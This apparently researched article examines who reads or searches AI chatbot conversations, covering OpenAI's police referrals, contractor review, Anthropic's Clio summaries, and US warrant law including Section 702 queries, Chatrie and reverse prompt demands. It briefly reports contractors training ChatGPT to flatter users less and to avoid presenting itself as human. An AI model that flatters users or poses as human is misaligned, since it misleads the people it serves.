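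OpenAI wrote that its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other, as Rijo recounts it, was about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. Police accused him of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy.

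His detention began around June 20, 54 days before his release, so the referral probably belongs to the second quarter and isn't one of the 200. If this is an error, it is a small one, but it matters because two anecdotes are the only evidence for the claim.

The farmer's lawyer denies that his client is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could show that the two were writing a story together, that ChatGPT tried to dissuade him, or that it encouraged him. Whether or not the farmer is guilty, half of a conversation is easy to misread, and a company that chooses which half the police see has a lot of influence over the case.

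OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 on the second half of 2026, with a new edition every six months. It will contain anonymized examples and "relevant data". But Rijo points out that the company has not committed to any particular measure, such as referrals by country or the number of bans, so it can choose which figures count as relevant.

### Contractors who read chats to improve the product

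Most people whose conversations are read by a stranger have probably done nothing to attract a scan. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, published by the technology site 404 Media on September 14, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes including whole conversations. The contractors rate and criticize the chatbot's replies. According to internal documents Cox saw, they are training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

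If this and the Pulitzer Center's description are both accurate for the same period, OpenAI has many more people reading chats to improve ChatGPT's conversational style than to look for danger.

The contractors don't see usernames, and a program called Privacy Filter is meant to remove personal details first. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, OpenAI warns on its page about the program that it can make mistakes and miss uncommon identifiers. Reviewers may also see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes reveals what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. A neighbor could recognize a nurse in a small town who has asked about her divorce, her employer and her son's illness, even if her name never appears.

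One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users did not know. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it informs them, and the company replied only after publication, pointing to a help page. On September 16, two days after the story appeared, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

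As Constantin explains, the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that the duty to inform people applies when a company collects their data, and that a court must judge that duty from the collecting company's point of view. OpenAI knows who its users are, so in Europe it could not defend itself just by arguing that the contractors can't tell whose chats they are reading.

Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. It told 404 Media that it reviews only the chats of users who have switched on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google displays a notice in its Gemini chatbot that humans review some saved chats. Asking users first is clearly better than relying on a help page, although it protects only those who understand what the setting does.

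The NSA's rules on querying would cover almost none of the work of contractors who rate AI replies. The system gives them conversations to read, so they see people's private words without entering a search term that they would have to justify.

### Summaries in place of chats

A company that only wants to know what people use its chatbot for doesn't have to show staff any conversations. Anthropic introduced the best-known method in December 2024 under the name Clio, in which its model Claude does the reading. Clio works in four steps:

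1. Claude goes through each conversation in a sample and writes a short summary of the topic, with an instruction to leave out personal details.
2. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together. Requests for help with a cover letter end up near requests for help with a résumé.
3. Claude writes a title and description for each group, again without personal details. Clio discards groups that come from too few people, because a group of three might identify them.
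4. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings, and a final automated check removes any that still contain private information.

A researcher can then see what share of conversations concerns job applications, for example, and open that heading to find narrower topics. Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

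Anthropic has used Clio since February 2025 for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, used a similar method. Classifiers sorted more than a million conversations, and no one on the team read the messages. These studies use classifiers, as the safety scan does, but they count the results and never send a flagged chat to a reviewer.

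Anthropic's safety staff also used Clio to find a network of accounts that were sending Claude similar automated requests to produce search engine spam. Each conversation looked harmless alone, and the pattern showed up only when Clio grouped them. Anthropic then removed the accounts, so in this case someone must have been able to trace the group back to the people in it. Clio also revealed errors by the classifiers that ordinarily scan chats. They had wrongly flagged some chats from job seekers who wanted help with their own résumés and from people working out combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons.

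Clio's minimum group size and its ban on tracing groups to accounts are settings that the company chose and can change, so the protection depends on who is allowed to use which version. Someone also has to decide what Claude looks for. Claude could sort conversations by occupation or, just as easily, by whether users criticize the company, and employees would not need to read any chats in either case.

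### Outside programmers

Outside programmers use a company's AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send text to a model and get text back.

According to OpenAI's 2025 developer documentation, the company by default kept prompts, replies and the results of its classifiers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Customers could apply for zero data retention, which excluded their text from these logs. OpenAI still scanned their images for child sexual abuse material and could keep suspicious ones for human review. Anthropic also offered zero-retention agreements, but still kept its safety classifiers' results for those customers.

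A provider can scan prompts even under a zero-retention contract, because the software can score each prompt as it passes through and keep the score after the text is gone. Deleting the text protects the customer from later searches by anyone, which is a great advantage for a hospital or a law firm. But a reviewer who has only the score cannot check whether an alarming sentence came from a screenplay. The contextual review that OpenAI describes for ChatGPT requires the text that such a contract removes.

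Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it ran Clio on part of its API traffic for safety investigations and restricted the results to authorized staff. It excluded certain accounts from this analysis, including those of trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements.

Another weakness of an API flag is that it identifies only the developer's account, and the person who typed the prompt may be one of a million customers unknown to the AI company. OpenAI asks developers to attach a scrambled identifier for each user, so that it can tell which one is causing trouble without learning the user's name. If that user seems about to hurt somebody, the AI company may have to ask the developer who the user is.

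Developers are also taking on some of the scanning. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, announced a new tool to detect child sexual abuse material and practical guidance for developers. As developers do more of this work, more companies search conversations, each with its own staff and its own criteria.

### The companies' own staff

AI companies' employees use the models all day, and their employers store at least some of their conversations and can analyze them. For a December 2025 study of how AI was changing its own employees' work, Anthropic drew on 200,000 transcripts of their sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, held between February and August of that year. The company published the results as totals and trends.

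Employers can also search internal records to investigate their staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT* describes a system for finding employees who leak to the press, with access to OpenAI's Slack messages, documents and emails. When an article with inside information appears, the system looks for files and channels containing that information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

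The search starts with a published text and produces a list of suspects, most of whom have leaked nothing. Slack messages and emails are conversations between colleagues, but an employer could run the same search on chatbot prompts. An engineer who pasted a confidential memo into a chatbot for a summary would then be listed along with whoever gave the memo to the reporter.

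## When a search of stored conversations needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Officials looking for evidence of a crime normally need a warrant, which must describe specifically what they may search. A judge issues a warrant only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence. The amendment restricts only the government, so an AI company can scan its users' chats without a warrant.

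The NSA doesn't need a warrant to record the shipping agent in Karachi, because he is a foreigner abroad. But the recordings include his calls with his cousin in Ohio, who has Fourth Amendment rights. The central legal dispute about Section 702 is whether the government needs a warrant to search the stored recordings for the cousin's conversations.

### Whether a query is a second search

The government argues that the search took place when it acquired the calls, which it did lawfully under procedures that the FISC approved. On this view, looking through them later is like a detective going back to his own case files. It would also be odd to require a warrant when an analyst looks up only the cousin's messages, but not when the analyst reads everything the Karachi agent sent and received, including those same messages.

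The FISC sided with the government in 2024, ruling that the agencies' procedures for targeting, minimization and querying satisfied the Fourth Amendment without a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026). The report also cites an unpublished opinion that a query "is not a separate search". Members of Congress relied on the same view in 2017, when they debated adding querying procedures to the law. Lawfare, a website on national security law, quotes the claim from that debate that "numerous federal courts" had read the Fourth Amendment this way.

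No analyst has time to read every stored conversation, which weakens the comparison between running a query and reading everything. A query finds one person's messages among millions in seconds, and without it they would probably stay unread.

Courts have also distinguished taking a thing from searching it. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police who lawfully take a phone from someone they are arresting still need a warrant to search it.

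### United States v. Hasbajrami

On September 6, 2011, federal agents arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident of the United States, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to support a terrorist organization and told him they had evidence from FISA surveillance. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence.

While he was in prison, the government revealed that some of this evidence came from earlier warrantless collection under Section 702. A judge let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again and kept the right to appeal that refusal.

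In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ruled that the government may collect a foreign target's emails without a warrant and need not stop when it learns that one of his correspondents is American. But the court treated a later query about that American as "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that must be reasonable in its own right.

The judges relied partly on *Riley* and partly on the size of the store. They wrote that a query would start to look "more like a general warrant" if agents could search the store for any American without a reason to suspect that person. General warrants were the open-ended search orders that British officials used in the American colonies, and the Fourth Amendment bans them. The court considered it ordinary police work for FBI agents to search the bureau's own files, but thought that searching a much larger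 store built by another agency for foreign intelligence raised different concerns. It had too little information about the queries on Hasbajrami to rule on them, so it sent the case back.

In December 2024, the district court became the first court to hold that a query using a US person's name or other identifier presumptively needs a warrant, even when the government collected the communications lawfully. The ruling became public the next month.

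The government invoked the foreign intelligence exception, which lets officials search without a warrant if their purpose goes well beyond ordinary law enforcement and getting a warrant would very probably hinder the collection of urgent intelligence. The court found that the government met the first condition but not the second. Agents had run the queries over many months, with no fast-moving plot and no evidence about to disappear, and the government never explained how getting a warrant would have hindered them. The judge added that the queries would have been unreasonable even if the exception had applied.

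The evidence stayed in the case anyway, because judges don't usually exclude evidence that officers gathered in good faith. The agents had followed court-approved procedures in 2011, long before they could have known that a warrant was necessary.

Critics disagree about whether the ruling goes too far or not far enough. Lawfare's article objects that it "stands alone". Other commentators, cited by the Congressional Research Service, think it protects Americans too little. They point out that the court assumed such queries serve national security, so in future cases the government would only have to explain why getting a warrant would have taken too long.

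Hasbajrami's case is now before the Second Circuit for a second time. The judges heard arguments on April 28, 2026, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026). The ACLU counts dozens of warrantless queries about Hasbajrami in 2011. It joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, in a brief that supports him and urges the judges to uphold the warrant requirement. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

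A win for Hasbajrami would have a limited effect. The FISC, which approves the querying procedures, would still not require a warrant. Federal trial judges within the Second Circuit could exclude evidence from a warrantless query, but an analyst who is looking for intelligence and doesn't expect a trial would have little reason to stop running such queries.

The ruling also wouldn't cover the kind of search that Picone described. It concerns terms that identify a US person. "Detonator" identifies nobody, but a search for it could bring up the cousin's call as easily as a search for the cousin's number. The ruling also covers only Section 702 data, not calls that the NSA intercepts under Executive Order 12333.

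### The warrant amendment that failed by one vote

Congress can require a warrant where the Constitution does not. In April 2024, a House amendment that would have required one for US-person queries failed on a 212-212 tie. The Biden administration opposed the amendment, though Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that it contained exceptions for imminent threats to life, people who consented to the search and known technical signatures of cyberattacks.

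The best argument against requiring a warrant is that agents often search for an American before they know anything about them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes such queries as a first step in assessing a possible threat, when officials "may not have probable cause". Kash Patel, the FBI director, told senators at his confirmation hearing that requiring a warrant for real-time searches did not fit with protecting Americans. If agents find an unknown Ohio phone number in a terrorist's contacts, they may want to know within minutes whether it belongs to an accomplice or a pizza shop.

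Many searches also concern victims. If foreign hackers seem to be preparing an attack on a hospital, the FBI may search for the hospital's name to find out what the hackers have already stolen. Whether a judge could approve that search would depend on the wording of the warrant rule. The ordinary criminal standard could allow it, since the search must probably turn up evidence but the hospital need not be guilty of anything. FISA's usual standard would not allow it, because the hospital is not an agent of a foreign power. The 2024 amendment's exception for consent would have covered many victims, provided the FBI could tell them why it was asking.

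Supporters of a warrant requirement reply that the workload is now manageable because the FBI's searches for Americans have fallen from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to a few thousand a year. Five thousand applications would still mean about 20 each working day, and the FISC has only eleven judges. But the exceptions would remove some of those applications, and requiring a warrant only to read messages, not to search for them, would reduce the number further. Three bills in the current Congress would require a warrant to access Americans' information in the Section 702 store. Depending on the final wording, an agent who searched for the Ohio number and found no results would not need a warrant.

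That version answers much of the objection about delay. It would still burden agents when a search finds messages but they can't show probable cause without reading them. This will happen in some investigations, and supporters of a warrant have to accept that agents will occasionally miss something as a result.

A similar requirement may take effect if Congress does nothing. The Congressional Research Service expected that the government would probably need individual court orders to query the collected data for US persons once the court's authorization under the old law ran out.

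### Chats in a company's hands

Police who want AI conversations have to get them from a company, and for decades American law gave people little protection for information companies held about them.

Under the third-party doctrine, a person has no reasonable expectation of privacy in information he voluntarily gives to somebody else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a bank customer's checks and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976). It reasoned that the customer had given them to the bank, whose employees saw them in the ordinary course of business, and had taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

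Taken literally, the doctrine would cover ChatGPT conversations too, because users send their messages to a company, and some of the company's reviewers and contractors read them.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained records of which cell towers a suspect's phone had used, without a warrant. The Court refused to apply the doctrine to these records. It held that a week of them revealed far more about a person than checks do, and that phone users don't really share this information, because hardly anyone can live without a phone and the phone creates the records automatically.

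On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States*. In 2019, a man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they got a warrant requiring Google to provide data on every phone within 150 meters around the time of the robbery. The lower courts disagreed on whether this was a search.

The justices ruled six to three that it was, even though the police had examined only two hours of location data. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion compares a user's location history to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them on its servers. A phone user does not give up privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

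Asking a chatbot about a rash is now ordinary. Chats can also reveal more than location records, since a chat can explain why someone went to a clinic where a location record may place her. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers on a conference panel made much the same argument before the ruling. They said that people tell chatbots their innermost thoughts, and that the chat history lets investigators look back through those thoughts with little effort.

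Still, *Chatrie* is about location data, and a court could find several differences between that and chatbot conversations. Once a user switched on Google's Location History, it recorded the phone's location in the background about every two minutes, while a chatbot user deliberately writes each sentence to the company's product. The closest older equivalent to a prompt may be a search query. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Fallon, a lawyer writing after *Chatrie*, cites *Kurtz* as an example of how aggressively some courts still apply the third-party doctrine. The panel also warned that a user's claim could weaken if a chatbot passes conversations to outside plug-ins or other companies' AI agents.

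Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but complained that the majority never explained why location data is not "truly shared" when bank records are. He asked whether his colleagues meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial". If they did, chats are almost certainly safe from warrantless demands. Before the ruling, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal decision on whether users can expect privacy in their chatbot histories.

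### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act also protects users, whether or not the Constitution does. Congress passed it in 1986, partly because it worried that the Fourth Amendment might not cover data on other people's computers. The act limits what communications and data storage services can disclose and sets out what kind of order the government needs to compel disclosure.

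The government usually needs a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of messages. The Stored Communications Act still allows a subpoena or a court order with a lower standard than a warrant in some cases, such as for emails more than 180 days old. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment protects stored email, and large technology companies have generally insisted on a warrant for contents since then.

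It is debatable whether a chatbot fits the act's 1986 definitions. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies digital surveillance law at Stanford, argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) that a communication does not need a person at the other end. She points out that courts have for over 20 years treated the data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, although only a computer answers. They have also counted words typed into a search engine as contents. By the same reasoning, the act covers both the prompt and the reply.

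Her argument is convincing, but the Perkins Coie panel thought the act's outdated definitions might still lead a judge to disagree. The act also doesn't exclude evidence that the government obtained by violating it, so a defendant who wants the chats kept out of a trial must rely on the Fourth Amendment as well.

In practice, federal investigators have been getting warrants. The FBI served one on xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, to obtain a known suspect's prompts. OpenAI's policy is to release the content of chats only for a warrant or its equivalent. Under xAI's policy at the time of Pfefferkorn's lecture, a subpoena could be enough. Until a court settles the matter, a user's protection depends partly on the policy of the company whose chatbot he uses.

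### Heppner and legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential discussions between people and their lawyers out of court. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, used Claude to work through his possible defenses and then shared the resulting documents with his lawyers. FBI agents found the documents when they searched his home.

In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could use Heppner's conversations with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to consult it. Anthropic also stated in its privacy policy that it might disclose users' data to the authorities, so he could not reasonably expect confidentiality. According to Futurism's *Mum's The Word*, the law firm Sher Tremonte now warns clients in its contract that they may lose privilege if they show privileged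 communications to an AI platform.

Privilege determines whether prosecutors can use a conversation they already hold lawfully, not whether they need a warrant to get it. *Heppner* does not let them demand chats from Anthropic without going to a judge, but a prosecutor could borrow *Heppner*'s reasoning about the privacy policy. In *Chatrie*, the majority counted it in users' favor that Google's prompts did not explain how their location data might reach the government. An AI company that does explain this could weaken its users' claim to privacy.

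A warrant requirement would also not stop opponents in civil suits from seeking stored conversations, as publishers did with ChatGPT conversations in their copyright case against OpenAI.

### The Sherlock Holmes prompt

The first publicly known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data came from an investigation of several child abuse sites on the dark web. Agents from Homeland Security Investigations were trying to identify the sites' administrator and knew only his online name. While chatting with an undercover agent, he mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its replies. In one prompt, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

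In September 2025 the investigators got a warrant for information about an unknown ChatGPT user. According to the Congressional Research Service, it described him by his Sherlock Holmes prompt, the approximate date of April 18, 2025, and ChatGPT's replies. The warrant required OpenAI to hand over the user's name, account credentials, session histories, internet addresses and other identifying details for that April. OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, Pfefferkorn writes in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, and the government has since arrested a suspect.

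The prompts were harmless and unrelated to the crime, so they were useful only for identifying the account. Many people might ask about Sherlock Holmes and Q, but ChatGPT writes a new answer each time, and two people are very unlikely to get the same long reply. The warrant therefore targeted one account, and the investigators already had good reason to think its owner ran the sites.

The search did go backward, from words to a name, so the Congressional Research Service describes the warrant as possibly the first federal reverse warrant for a chatbot. Pfefferkorn also sees it as a sign of more such searches, because a company that can find one account from a piece of text can probably find a thousand. But she considers this warrant properly limited. Although the police had no name, they had still described one person, much as they might describe a suspect by his fingerprints.

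### Everyone who typed a prompt

A reverse prompt demand would have no such suspect. Suppose someone in Cleveland dies after being poisoned with a rare plant toxin. Detectives ask OpenAI for every user in Ohio who asked about the toxin in the previous month, and OpenAI finds 400. They include nursing students, a crime novelist and a woman whose dog has eaten something in the garden. The poisoner may be among them, or may have looked up the toxin in a library instead.

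The legal argument is about what the police must have probable cause to believe. In *Chatrie*, the government said the police needed only good reason to believe that Google's database contained information that would help solve the crime. By that standard, the Cleveland warrant is probably fine, since a poisoner quite likely asked a chatbot. Chatrie's lawyers compared the warrant in his case to a general warrant and argued that it lacked probable cause. If the police need a reason to suspect each person whose data they obtain, the Cleveland warrant fails for at least 399 of the 400.

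The Supreme Court did not choose between these views and sent the question back to the appeals court. Another federal appeals court had ruled in 2024 that a warrant for every phone in an area was a general warrant and therefore invalid. No federal court has issued a binding decision on reverse demands for chats.

Google and the police had developed a staged process to reduce the harm. Google first gave the police location data for 19 unnamed users. The police then asked for more data on nine, and finally for the names of three, including Chatrie. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that at least the last two stages were unconstitutional, because the police chose whom to investigate further without going back to a judge. The police had originally wanted everything on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

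Removing names would protect chatbot users less than it protects people in location data. A dot on a map can be hard to connect to a person, but a month of chats may mention an employer, a diagnosis and a child's name. A reverse prompt warrant would therefore need to limit the first stage to very little text, perhaps just the matching prompt, and require a judge's approval for each later stage.

A match is also less certain in a search of conversations than in a search of phone locations. Location data can show, within some measurement error, whether a phone was within 150 meters of the credit union. People ask about a poison in many different ways, so a search for an exact sentence would miss most of them. A search by meaning would need an AI model to pick out the conversations that were about poisoning someone, and its mistakes would put innocent people on a police list.

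An article from Best Lawyers, a publisher of lawyer rankings, argues that the stronger challenge to a demand for chats may rest on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A list of everyone who asked about a protest or an abortion would discourage people from asking, even if the police never charged anyone.

OpenAI has some grounds for refusing. When Pfefferkorn wrote about the Homeland Security warrant, OpenAI's policy required a demand to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", which the Cleveland warrant would not do. EFF wants AI companies to promise to fight bulk demands in court and to warn users before handing over their data, so that users can object themselves.

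Google's experience suggests that AI companies should decide early where to store chat histories. Google received 982 warrants in 2018 asking which phones had been in a given area, and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved location histories from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. An AI company could store chat histories on users' devices too, but its safety staff could not then review a dangerous user's old conversations.

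### When a company's scan becomes the government's

Most AI conversations that police receive without requesting them come from the companies' own scans. The Fourth Amendment normally does not apply to these scans because private companies run them. Similarly, a landlord who finds a gun in a tenant's closet and calls the police may have broken the lease, but he has not carried out a government search.

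In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court allowed the agents to look again without a warrant, but only because they learned little beyond what the employees had already found. By that reasoning, once Anthropic's reviewers had read and reported the Florida woman's messages about the sheriff's office, deputies could read those messages without a warrant. They would normally need a warrant to read the rest of her account. The Stored Communications Act also allows a company to disclose chats voluntarily when it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury.

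The situation changes if the company is acting for the government. If the deputies had asked Anthropic to keep watching the woman's account and report anything new, a court would probably treat Anthropic's monitoring as the deputies' own. Many courts consider whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the company was trying to help the police or had its own reasons. AI companies have their own reasons for scanning, such as keeping violent users and illegal material off their services.

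Government regulation can also make a private search subject to the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required some drug and alcohol tests of railroad workers and left others up to the railroads. The Court applied the amendment even to the optional tests, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted them and arranged to share the results. It still upheld the tests as reasonable without a warrant.

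Congress has avoided this problem with child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online services to report it when they learn of it, but not to look for it. For that reason, courts have generally treated the companies' scans as private searches. A law that required AI companies to report threats they happened to find could follow the same model. A law that required them to scan every conversation for threats would give defendants a good argument that the scan was a warrantless government search of every user.

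The need for a warrant may also depend on whether an employee of the company has already viewed the material. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a user's files to known abuse images, and Google reported them without any employee opening them. A police officer then opened them without a warrant. A federal appeals court ruled that he had gone further than Google and so had conducted his own search. Two other appeals courts have decided similar cases the other way.

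Those judges could rely on a match with a file that somebody had once examined, whereas an AI classifier that flags a new conversation as threatening only estimates that it is. If a company forwarded flagged conversations straight to the police to save its reviewers' time, an officer would be the first person to read them, and the case for requiring a warrant would be stronger than it was in *Wilson*.

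## What counts as a search and what the log records

An FBI agent who searches Section 702 data for an American has to give a reason, get approval and leave a record that the Justice Department later audits. None of these requirements apply if the agent reaches the same messages in a way that the FBI doesn't count as a query, so the auditors have no record to review. For more than ten years, a menu in the FBI's main system for this data gave agents a way to do this.

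### The definition of a query

Four agencies search Section 702 data: the FBI, the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Counterterrorism Center. Congress first defined "query" in law in January 2018, and each agency has its own querying procedures. *Querying Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024) defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve unminimized communications, or data about them, from an FBI system. An agent who only checks whom someone has phoned has therefore run a query, even without opening a message.

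A search term can be anything a person might type into an internet search engine, including an ordinary word. If an analyst searched Section 702 data for "detonator", that would be a query but not a US-person query, so the extra rules for searches about Americans would not apply.

In the FBI's example, "Ford Crown Victoria" by itself names only a product, but the same words with a license plate number are a US-person query term if the agent wants information about a particular American. Details that don't identify anyone separately, such as a job and a small town, can also identify somebody when combined.

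Agents often don't know a person's nationality. Unless there is reason to think otherwise, the FBI presumes that someone in the United States is a US person and that someone who is abroad, or whose location is unknown, is not. An American student in Berlin may therefore be presumed foreign, and a search for her would not be recorded as a search for a US person.

Under the FBI's definition, sorting results by date is not a second query. Neither is running a script that replaces an American's name with "U.S. Person 1" throughout a spreadsheet to protect that person. The FBI also records its employees' computer use to monitor them, and searching those recordings for that purpose doesn't count as a query, even if they contain intercepted messages.

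Some searches count as queries but don't need an intelligence purpose, such as those that test a system, mark spam or comply with a court order. Agents who use a US-person term in one of these searches must still leave a record. This is a good rule that AI companies could copy. Engineers who repair a database need to search it, but one of them could also look up an ex-wife, and only the log would reveal it.

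Default settings have a large effect on the number of queries. *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article critical of the FBI on the national security law website Just Security, traces the fall in the bureau's figures. In 2021, a search of the FBI's combined databases included the Section 702 store unless the agent opted out, and the bureau counted up to 3.4 million US-person queries. The FBI then made agents opt in, and it counted about 200,000 the next year. It reported 57,094 for 2023, but by then it had switched to a count that approximates how many Americans its agents searched for, which is lower than the number of searches.

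### A log that didn't identify the Americans

The 2018 law required querying procedures under which "a record is kept of each United States person query term". The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center proposed to record the US-person terms and the reason for each search. The FBI proposed to go on logging every term its agents used. It argued that a log of all terms must include the US-person terms, which is true, but the log would not show which terms those were.

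On October 18, 2018, Judge James Boasberg of the FISC ruled that the FBI's log did not satisfy the law. He also looked at how the bureau had followed similar rules in the past, and concluded that its querying and minimization procedures violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. As a remedy, he suggested that agents write down why they believed a search for an American was justified, but the government appealed instead.

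The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which reviews the FISC's decisions, agreed with Boasberg about the log in *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018* (2019). It reasoned that nobody could use the FBI's records to give Congress or a court a list of the Americans whom agents had searched for, or even a representative sample. The government objected that the judges were adding the word "separate" to the statute. The judges replied that the FBI could keep all its search terms in one place, as long as a reader could generally tell which ones concerned Americans.

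The ruling put a fairly light burden on agents, who have to mark US-person terms only as far as is "reasonably feasible" and may rely on presumptions about nationality instead of investigating each person. The review court did not decide whether Boasberg was right about the Fourth Amendment, because the FBI had to rewrite its procedures anyway.

The FBI must now record the term and date of each query and an identifier for the person who ran it. It must keep this record for at least five years, along with a record of the written reason and any approval. If a system can't produce the query record automatically, the agent must write it by hand. Agents may use such a system only when one with automatic records would not be good enough.

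The repeal of Section 702 in June 2026 removed the duty from the statute, but the procedures stay in force until March 2027.

Correctly marking which queries concern Americans has proved difficult. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) puts the share of wrongly marked queries at about 5.7%, 2.3% and 7.5% in three successive sets of reviews, although the last sample was small and one field office made a disproportionate number of the mistakes. In December 2024 the government reported 2,275 US-person queries for the latest quarter. It also reported 261 queries wrongly marked as concerning an American, 113 of them deliberately during system tests, and 56 that concerned an American but were not marked that way.

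The 56 are more worrying than the 261 because a query about an American that is wrongly marked "foreigner" escapes the Justice Department's audit, which covers every query the FBI marks as concerning an American. A sample check may still catch it.

### The participants filter

The menu was part of the participants filter, which had been in the FBI's system since 2014. When an agent chose a case file or a target's account, the filter listed the people who had communicated with that target, sometimes with the number of times each appeared. The agent could then pick a name and read that person's messages. In the shipping agent's file, the cousin in Ohio might appear with a 40 beside his name, and an FBI agent could have read all 40 messages after a click or two.

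The FBI did not treat use of the filter as a query. In August 2024, Justice Department reviewers noticed the filter while visiting a field office. The government began investigating whether using it involved queries, and the next month the FISC ordered further reports on this. In February 2025, the department concluded that when an agent picked a name, the filter ran a new search with that person's account as the query term, rather than only sorting results. The FBI switched the filter off that month. Later in 2025, it brought back a version that records each use as a query and prompts the agent for the usual information.

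Nobody knows how often agents used the old version. The department told the court that it did not "presently have access to historical data" that would show whether the searches had followed the rules. The filter was already four years old when Congress passed the 2018 law, so searches in those first four years did not breach it.

The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board think the risks to privacy were probably "minimal". Except in rare cases, the filter returned messages that the agent's first query had already returned. The staff also cite the Justice Department's view that most of these searches, though not necessarily all, would have met the legal standard if the first query had. The department's inspector general found no evidence that agents used the filter for improper searches about Americans, but this is weak reassurance because the records that might have shown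 such searches did not exist.

The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, is mainly concerned with searches that went uncounted. Its *FISA Section 702* (2026) calls the true number of US-person queries in 2024 "unknown and likely unknowable". The official figure was 5,518. Just Security adds that the 2025 figure of 7,413 is also incomplete, because the government's reporting year begins in December, when the filter was still running. The FBI's much-improved compliance rate also leaves out the filter searches, because nobody audited them.

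The critics are clearly right about the numbers. The staff have a point about privacy, because an agent who had properly retrieved all the Karachi agent's messages could have scrolled down to the cousin's. This argument is more convincing for a target with 30 messages than for one with 30,000, which nobody would read through. But the first query was about a foreigner, so it didn't require the approval needed to search for an American, and the filter then let the agent search for one without that approval.

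The Justice Department's conclusion depended on how the software worked internally. If FBI engineers had built the filter to hide everybody else's messages without running a new search, using it might have counted as sorting. The agent would have seen the same 40 messages, and the cousin would have had no more privacy. If a definition treats these two designs differently, an agency has a reason to choose the one that requires no paperwork.

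### The secret ruling of March 2026

Just Security warned that other agencies, or other FBI systems, might have similar undiscovered tools. Press accounts of the FISC's March 17, 2026 opinion suggest that they did. According to the Brennan Center's summary of reports in the New York Times and the Washington Post, the FBI had been using a second filter without following the rules, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and the CIA had similar tools.

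The court told the agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools", according to The American Prospect (2026), which was quoting the Times. The Times had obtained talking points that the administration sent to Congress. VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, adds that the judges objected to analysts retrieving Americans' messages without the required approvals, reasons or records. The judges still approved the program for another year.

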